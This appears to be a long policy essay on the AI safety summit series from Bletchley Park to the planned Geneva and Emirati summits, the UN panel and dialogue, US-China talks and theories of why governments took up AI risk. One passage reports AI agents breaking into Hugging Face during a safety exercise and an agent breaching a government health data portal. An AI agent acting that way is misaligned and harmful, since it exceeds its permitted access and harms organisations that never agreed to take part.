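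### A host from the Global South

India was the first host from outside the rich world, and its summit was mainly about the division between "AI makers" and "AI takers" that poorer countries had complained about at Bletchley Park. The governments recognised that countries need affordable computing, data and internet connections before they can develop AI or even use it much. They took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to these resources, and of a Global AI Impact Commons, through which one country can copy a use of AI that has worked in another.

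These aims are reasonable, but "taking note" of a voluntary charter doesn't commit anyone to supply chips. India could do more at home, where its government already offered researchers and start-ups about 38,000 graphics processors through a public portal and announced 20,000 more. Indian developers also presented their own language models that week, including a government-backed one that covers 22 Indian languages. Countries without India's budget or engineers gained much less from the meeting. Vaishnaw said India had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, and most poor countries could not attract investment on that scale, whoever hosted the summit.

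Critics called the event a trade fair and objected that company heads had their own round table beside the leaders' session, while unions and human rights groups had nothing comparable. The TUC and others had made a similar complaint in 2023, so a host from the Global South did not change who got the most access. It did make it harder to leave countries that mostly use AI, rather than develop it, out of future summits. For a government mainly concerned with whether its farmers and clinics can get AI at all, that was probably a larger gain than another paragraph on catastrophic misuse.

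### The United Nations panel and dialogue

Two UN processes now run beside the summits. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, and both exclude military uses of AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Like Yoshua Bengio's team, they do not recommend policies. The UN General Assembly appointed them a few days before the New Delhi summit by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Bengio's report has a narrower subject and depends on the support of about 30 countries. The UN panel can claim a mandate from nearly every country, which may make its findings harder to dismiss for governments that had no part in the Bletchley Park summit. But its much broader brief leaves less room for the technical detail that officials need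 to understand what a frontier model can do.

The other process is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every UN member. The first began in Geneva on 6 July 2026 with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, spoke there for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about forty governments that promotes human rights online. He wanted AI governance to be based on human rights and warned about arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. He also thought the UN should set an example in its own use of AI.

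The dialogue is in some respects what the summits were becoming. It includes countries with no frontier developers, and it covers development and rights as well as safety. Now that it exists, there is less need for a summit series whose main strength is wide attendance. However, the dialogue has no power over companies, and the United States, where most of the leading ones are based, voted against the panel that advises it. The dialogue moves to New York in 2027.

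### Geneva in 2027 and the Emirates in 2028

Rösti announced at the July dialogue that the next summit would take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss government has since chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity and social progress, and the conditions for developing and using it responsibly. The government says it wants concrete partnerships and initiatives that will outlast the meeting. Rösti has also said that Switzerland will press for developing countries to have a part in AI, and for closer links between rule-making, science and practical use.

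Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is leading the preparations. Her appointment may make scientists more involved in the summit than they were in Paris or New Delhi, but the published priorities do not mention frontier models or testing.

The core event is to cost about 6 million Swiss francs, part of which the government hopes to raise from business. Sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results, according to PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027*. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that, to limit costs, there will be no meeting of heads of state and government.

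Without leaders present, ministers and officials can spend two days on the substance, free of security lockdowns and speeches for audiences at home. Ministers negotiated the most specific text of the series, in Seoul. But the leaders' presence also explains why companies took the first two summits seriously. Prime ministers attended the meeting that produced the 2023 testing plan, and a company head may find it easier to send a deputy to a meeting of ministers.

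The United Arab Emirates is due to host the summit in 2028. It has a larger stake in frontier AI than Switzerland or India. Two Emirati organisations signed the Seoul commitments, and Emirati investors are backing the large data-centre campus planned near Paris. The Emirates restrict political speech and protest, so the campaign groups that complained about access in 2023 and 2026 may face more restrictions there.

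### Agents, and a briefing at the Security Council

In the summer of 2026, the actions of AI systems made safety a major political issue again. In July, nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks online with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during what was supposed to be a safety exercise. The agents ran on models built by OpenAI. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and other developers reported incidents of their own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

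None of this was a full loss of control. But earlier evidence of that risk had come mostly from staged experiments, while these agents had reached real organisations that had not agreed to take part.

On 23 September Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. Neither had spoken at the Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023. The Council is one of the few bodies that can place binding duties on states, so it was a more serious audience than any summit. But it is unlikely to act, because the United States can veto a resolution and has said it does not want international rules.

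### The dialogue between the United States and China

Chinese and US negotiators held a first dialogue on AI during the September round of trade talks in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the dialogue would continue and that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

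The two governments used different terms for the subject of the dialogue. President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", and the White House said that Xi had accepted it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese version of the agreement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The difference is only in vocabulary, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, including systems far less capable than the superintelligence Nick Bostrom wrote about.

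Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* explained what the channel would need to work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the most likely reason for a warning was an AI agent that had got into computers in the other country without permission. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how severe an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

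Triolo's first condition would be hard for Washington to meet, because an American official can pass on a warning only if a company has told the government what happened. Trump revoked the federal reporting rules in January 2025, and California's law requires incident reports to go to the state.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in a November speech before travelling to China. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state agency Sputnik. In 2023, Matt Clifford had told British MPs that testing was too intrusive to share with China. Exchanging methods is less sensitive than sharing models or results, but it is odd that the administration planned to discuss testing with Beijing only weeks after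 asking American companies to withhold new models from the British institute.

The rivalry between the United States and China continued. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which closed off one way for Chinese companies to use hardware they cannot buy. In the same week India and eight other countries joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, as Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported. India, which had hosted a summit on sharing AI with all humanity nine months earlier, was now helping to secure supplies for the American side.

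Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries will cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

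Those positions are compatible, because a hotline does not require either country to slow down or to let anyone inspect its laboratories. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of September might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes four layers of control. The companies would monitor their models during training and use, to detect dangerous skills in areas such as biosecurity and to stop the models from hacking or accessing systems they should not. An internal team would check that this monitoring worked, an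 external auditor would check it again, and a board committee would review the whole arrangement.

The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "self-policing". In June he had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring saw the accord as a move away from that approach.

The accord provides stronger oversight than the Seoul commitments because it adds outside auditors and directors. But it is weaker on what companies do when they find serious risks, since none of its four layers matches the promise in Seoul to stop if a company cannot reduce the risks enough.

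The administration followed up on the accord. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and announced dates for the next steps. Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. It will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then.

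Those deadlines are short, and outsiders can check some of them, which was also the best feature of the Seoul commitments. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the White House has not promised that the auditors' findings will be public. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force. On the day of the signing, however, the vice president praised working with companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

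### Proposals to reform the series

Governments that wanted to act on AI safety in the autumn of 2026 did so without waiting for the Geneva summit, partly because a yearly meeting cannot respond to an accident in July. Another reason is that the series is loosely organised. Each host picks the name, agenda and guests, and nobody is responsible for checking whether the last summit's promises were kept. People who follow the summits have suggested a permanent secretariat, fixed rules for choosing hosts, and a narrower agenda.

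A secretariat would keep the records, prepare meetings and report on whether governments and companies had done what they promised. It might have helped at the Paris summit, for example, where the governments did not comment on which companies had published their safety frameworks. A small staff could have given them a list.

The case against a secretariat is that it would need money, a home and a mandate, and governments would argue about all three. The United States would probably see it as the start of the global regulator it opposes. The OECD and the UN already have staff who work on AI, and the British institute already serves as secretariat to the scientific report. The G20 has a cheaper arrangement, in which the previous, current and next hosts prepare the meetings together without a permanent office. The summits have done something like this twice, when Britain co-hosted Seoul and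 India co-chaired Paris, and doing so regularly would cost little.

Hosts currently volunteer, and the other countries accept. Under fixed rules, the summit might rotate between regions, as the UN climate conferences do, and a host might have to invite certain participants and keep certain items on the agenda. Countries could then plan ahead, and no host could drop a subject because it was inconvenient or did not help attract investors. But volunteers are enthusiastic and pay for the summit. Britain organised the Bletchley Park summit within five months of announcing it because its prime minister wanted it, and a government that hosted only because its turn had come might do the minimum. A host like France in 2025, which had little wish to discuss extreme risks, might also ignore rules on the agenda, and nobody could enforce them.

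The proposal for a narrower agenda most directly addresses the purpose of the summit series. New Delhi did little to disprove Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning after Paris that a summit covering everything would produce weak results. The Nuclear Security Summits, which the United States started in 2010 to keep nuclear material away from terrorists, are a precedent for a narrower agenda. They kept to that subject for four meetings, and countries arrived with specific promises. Ukraine, for example, gave up its highly enriched uranium.

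But that comparison also shows the limits of the idea. Most governments at those summits already agreed that terrorists should not have uranium, and they lost little by giving up a small stock of it. There is no such agreement about frontier models, which companies and governments badly want to build. A narrow summit would also give most countries little reason to attend, even though they would still face the consequences of an accident. China might also stay out of a precise agreement, as it did in Seoul, though it joined the vague ones before and after.

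Bletchley Park had a partial answer, with everybody attending the first day and a smaller group discussing testing on the second. A future host could do the same and leave most of the development agenda to the UN dialogue, which now has the wider membership. The smaller group would have to include China this time to deal with accidents that cross borders, and it could discuss a specific measure, the hotline agreed in September. Switzerland is better placed to try this than most countries because it has good relations with both powers and a long history of hosting their talks, though without heads of government in Geneva it would have to rely on ministers.

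## Why governments took up the concern in 2023

In 2021 many officials still doubted that they needed to plan for technologies that might threaten all of humanity. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports interviews with civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and with people from companies and campaign groups. Scepticism was one of the four main themes in their answers. In 2023 all four institutions were discussing the risks of the most capable AI models.

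People who have studied this change, or took part in it, give five main explanations: a visible jump in what AI could do, years of preparation by a network of experts, companies that wanted rules to suit them, competition between countries, and pressure from the public.

### Three theories about how governments take up a subject

The American political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that a subject reaches the top of a government's agenda when three conditions hold at once. Officials have to notice a problem, often because of a striking event. Specialists need to have a workable proposal ready, which they may have written years before. And political conditions have to be favorable, for example because a new leader wants an issue to take up. Kingdon called this a policy window, and it may not last long.

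*Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) treats the launch of ChatGPT as the striking event. Leicht (2024) writes in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that organisations worried about frontier AI saw a window open and worked hard to use it, but that it was probably too small for their ambitions. Kingdon's theory is useful for describing 2023, but it doesn't help us choose between the five explanations, because it predicts that several causes will coincide. It is also easy to fit to almost any decision afterwards.

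Peter Haas, another political scientist, wrote in 1992 about "epistemic communities", networks of professionals whom governments accept as authorities on a subject. According to *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations about the Space Debris Problem* (2023), they differ from interest groups because their members share criteria for judging whether a claim is correct. They lose their authority if their proposals go beyond what they know. Mai'a Cross later revised the theory to put more weight on a community's unity than on its expertise.

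*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied Cross's five conditions for expert influence to AI researchers: the issue is uncertain and prominent; the experts have access to decision-makers; they get involved early, while the questions are still technical; they are more credible and united than their competitors; and the policy field is coherent. The paper concluded that all five already held. If so, the conditions cannot be sufficient, because governments did not act until 2023. More likely, AI was not yet prominent enough in 2020 to meet the first condition.

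A later study, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describes a narrower "AI safety epistemic community". Its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, and keep in touch through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. This group was fairly united, but AI experts as a whole were not. The Blavatnik School of Government commentary on Bletchley Park reported a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" there about what the problem was. Haas's theory therefore fits how the safety researchers organised themselves better than it fits their authority.

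Securitisation is the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) looked for it in 25 American texts by government bodies, technical organisations and news media, labelling passages by theme and counting the labels. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, 10.67% of the labels were for militarisation and 3.34% for regulation, compared with 1.60% and 20.32% in President Biden's executive order. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe the commission's language as one of threat, with China as the adversary, and the order's as one of risk, which calls for precautions rather than emergency action. In the 2023 extinction statement, by contrast, the threat was to humanity as a whole.

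Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that Britain changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and the view that AI threatened humanity. That seems right about the language, but the measures were not exceptional. Britain held a conference, set up a research institute and collected voluntary promises. Of the measures governments had taken by the end of 2023, the American limits on chip exports come closest to being exceptional, and officials justified those by citing China.

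### Five explanations and what they predict

Matt Clifford gave the clearest official version of the view that governments acted because AI was becoming more capable, in his evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. He said Sunak had seen that existing systems had surprised the people who made them, and that this was "the calm before the storm", with much more powerful systems due in 2024. Clifford also thought the risk from the models of the day was relatively low, so the government was acting on a forecast. He was defending a summit he had just helped to run, but his account fits the dates, since white papers and speeches changed within months of the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

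Governments took up the concern partly because people could see the jump in capability. When OpenAI released GPT-3 to selected developers in 2020, it impressed specialists but drew little attention from heads of government. ChatGPT ran on an improved version of that model and was available to anyone with a web browser.

**The expert network.** The think tanks and institutes had people and papers ready when officials wanted advice. TIME reported that Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience spent much of her time before the summit advising British officials on technical details. In August, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) published a briefing on how the government should respond to AI risk. Their co-authors included Whittlestone and Shahar Avin, who had helped to lead the 2018 report on malicious use. Sunak had already announced the summit by then, so the briefing could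 affect only its outcome.

**Company interests.** The heads of the leading developers met Sunak, supported the summit and signed the extinction statement. They might have wanted rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow, or promises that would make binding rules look unnecessary.

**Rivalry and prestige.** Governments may take up a subject because they don't want another country to write the rules. In autumn 2023, China, Britain, the G7 and the United States announced plans for governing AI within two weeks of one another. *Governance fix?* (Ulnicane, 2024) studied the G7's work, OECD reports and the British summit. It found several overlapping centres of decision-making that worked together, but a small number of developed countries dominated them.

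In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten the future of humanity. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It is harder to show that public concern influenced governments. In Britain, voters were far more concerned about prices and the health service than about AI.

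The most careful study of the link covers an earlier period. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) compared 4.9 million tweets about AI by the American public with 1,477 by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019, to see whether shifts in one group's attention came before shifts in the other's. Public attention came before congressional attention for AI in general and for its economic side, but not for its ethical side, in which Schiff included safety. Congress was already more interested in ethics than the public was. By his counts, about 28% of its tweets on AI mentioned ethics, against 5% of the public's. Schiff warns that his method can't firmly establish cause, and people who tweet about AI aren't typical voters.

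The explanations lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What it would predict |
|---|---|
| Capability | Governments in many countries react soon after a striking new system, and react again when a better one appears |
| Expert network | Action comes first where the network is strongest, and on the subjects it had prepared |
| Company interests | Governments adopt rules that suit the leading companies, and those companies resist any others |
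| Rivalry and prestige | Governments hurry to get ahead of one another, and lose interest when the subject stops helping them |
| Protest and opinion | Action follows protests and growing worry, and lasts as long as the worry does |

### Why there was no summit in 2018

The House of Lords committee proposed a London summit in 2018, but the government did not hold it, even though much of what Britain had in 2023 was already in place. The Oxford and Cambridge institutes had been advising Parliament for two years, and the report on malicious use had just come out. Britain also had the ambition, and Ritchie and colleagues quote Theresa May telling the Davos meeting in January 2018 that she was "absolutely determined" to make the country the place for AI companies to set up.

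The absence of a summit in 2018 counts most heavily against prestige as an explanation of the timing, because leaving the EU gave Britain at least as much reason to look for a new role then as in 2023. It also shows that an expert network with a case to make could not bring about a summit by itself, although the 2018 network was smaller and poorer than the later one. The comparison favours advances in AI capability as the explanation, since a government could hardly have called a meeting on frontier models in 2018, when GPT-2 did not yet exist and the best-known systems played board games.

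The two years differ in other ways, though. Without Brexit to deal with, May's government might have held the summit the Lords had proposed before any jump in capability, but it would have been about the ethics of AI in general.

The network also cannot explain how widespread the reaction was in 2023. Most of the organisations that effective altruists funded were in Britain and the United States, yet the G7 under Japan, the UN Security Council and China all took up advanced AI within a year of ChatGPT's release. The network better explains what the reaction focused on, since loss of control and the testing of models before release were most prominent in the country where these experts had the closest links with officials.

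### Why Britain convened and the EU legislated

The capability of AI models explains why Britain and the EU both acted in the summer of 2023, but not why Britain organised a summit and the EU wrote a law. Officials in London and Brussels could use the same chatbots and read the same warnings. Sunak announced his summit on 7 June, and a week later the European Parliament voted to add rules on foundation models to the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. The final text presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

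Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, attribute such differences to the habits of each government. They used software to map which words occur near one another in policy documents from the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. "Safety" was most closely associated with "health" in the EU's documents, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. The most influential terms in the EU's map were about certifying products. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words but regulate different things.

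Part of this result may come from the choice of documents. The AI Act is a law about putting products on the market, while Biden's order gives instructions to federal agencies, so their wording would probably differ even if the governments had agreed about AI. Guo and Zhang left out Britain, but their main idea fits it well. The EU already had a draft law, so it added a section. Britain had spent years promising light regulation. In 2021 its technology secretary, Oliver Dowden, had called Brexit a "fresh opportunity to set the global path for digital regulation", as Ritchie and colleagues quote him. Britain also lacks, as they point out, America's direct influence over the AI companies and the EU's power over a huge market, so calling a meeting was one of the few ways it could lead.

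The comparison therefore suggests that national position and prestige better explain the form that action took. It weakens the view that the companies got whatever they wanted, because the same companies lobbied in Brussels and ended up with a binding law. Public opinion doesn't do much to explain why the EU chose a law and Britain a conference either, since there is no obvious sign that continental Europeans were much more worried than the British.

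### Why attention fell in 2025

Capability alone does not explain how concerned governments were about AI safety. By the Paris summit, models were much better than they had been at the time of the Bletchley Park summit, and the *International AI Safety Report* had just described stronger evidence of danger. Yet the Paris hosts gave safety only a minor place, and neither the New Delhi summit nor the plans for Geneva made it a main subject again.

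The expert network had not shrunk, and it had gained state institutes and an official report, so its strength cannot explain the fall in government interest. Public opinion cannot explain it either, because Pew found in 2025 that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, almost the same share as in 2023. But the politics had changed, as Sunak had lost office, Trump had replaced Biden, and France wanted investment. This favours the explanation based on rivalry and prestige, which predicts that governments will drop a subject when it no longer serves them.

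Visible events seem to move governments much more than steady improvements in capability do. Capability may still matter, but a new model that does somewhat better on difficult tests attracts less attention than a chatbot that everybody suddenly uses. Chatham House lists several things that help a crisis lead to effective governance, including how people describe the incident and whether the most important countries and companies have similar incentives. In 2025 there was no incident that everyone recognised as a crisis, and the incentives of these countries and companies had diverged. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, governments and companies took up safety again within weeks, even in Washington.

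### The charge of regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, and that the rules mainly benefit the industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is especially prone to this because the technology changes fast, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few firms have most of the resources.

Applied to 2023, the argument is roughly that the leading companies stood to gain from certain kinds of rules, or from having none, and had unusual access to politicians who needed their help to understand the technology. On this account, the companies used that access to direct attention to distant dangers and to promote remedies they had designed themselves, and the public got worse policy as a result.

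There is good evidence that industry had access to policymakers. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues report that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, and that 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission that year were with industry. In early 2024 they also interviewed policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, and in 15 of the 17 interviews experts named agenda-setting as an important form of influence. The examples included companies' own safety policies and the White House commitments, because a government that starts from a company's existing practice may never ask for much more.

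The last step of the argument is the hardest to prove. Wei and colleagues say that policy is captured only when industry influence leads to a result that harms the public interest, so access is not enough. Most of their interviewees did not think American policy was captured at that point. They worried more about weak rules, or none at all, than about rules that would keep out competitors. One economist said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The lead author was a fellow at RAND, which some critics regard as part of the network that promoted fears about AI, but the main findings are unflattering to the companies.

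Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, make the stronger charge of "government complicity". Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026), in *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, argue that large technology companies now influence the problems officials notice, the proposals they consider and the politics around them, whereas most interest groups influence only one of these. According to the National University of Singapore's article *Big tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*, the researchers found fewer clashes between companies and governments than they had expected. This might be because companies had captured governments, or because both wanted growth.

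The companies' conduct is a better test, because what they asked for can be compared with what they did when a legislature offered it. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI had told EU officials that GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in itself. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Eight days later, on the day he met Sunak, he said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. That autumn Mistral lobbied to weaken the Act's rules on general-purpose models, with help from its co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister who had criticized technology companies.

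In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so start-ups were mostly exempt. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 California passed a milder act, which Anthropic supported. Altman, who had proposed licences in 2023, told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".

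Defenders of the companies reply that firms trying to use regulation to keep out competitors would have welcomed SB 1047. This answers Stigler's version of the charge well, but it hardly addresses the version Wei's interviewees feared. In that version, companies praise regulation in general but oppose specific proposals, which fits Altman's record quite well.

But even that version does not explain why governments took up the subject. A company that wants no rules can keep quiet about extinction. Most of the industry did, including Meta, and Meta's chief AI scientist ridiculed the idea. Several of the people who raised the alarm had been writing about the danger before they had anything to sell. Company influence explains much better why the promises of 2023 were voluntary than why governments asked for them. Sunak also had his own reasons for avoiding legislation.

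### PauseAI's claim

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants an international treaty to stop the development of more powerful AI. The group says in *Why we need AI Safety Summits* that its primary goal was to convince one government to organise an AI safety summit, and that Britain announced one "just 5 weeks" after the group's first protest. Readers are likely to infer that the protest caused the announcement, though PauseAI does not quite say so.

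The order of events is weak evidence of PauseAI's influence. Much else happened that spring, including the extinction statement, and the British government already wanted to lead the international discussion before PauseAI held its first protest. A small new group could have influenced an official without leaving a trace, but PauseAI offers no letter, meeting or witness to show that it did.

The group's later experience does not strengthen the claim. On 13 May 2024 it protested again, to persuade ministers to go to Seoul and begin negotiating a treaty for a pause. The ministers who met there did not begin such negotiations.
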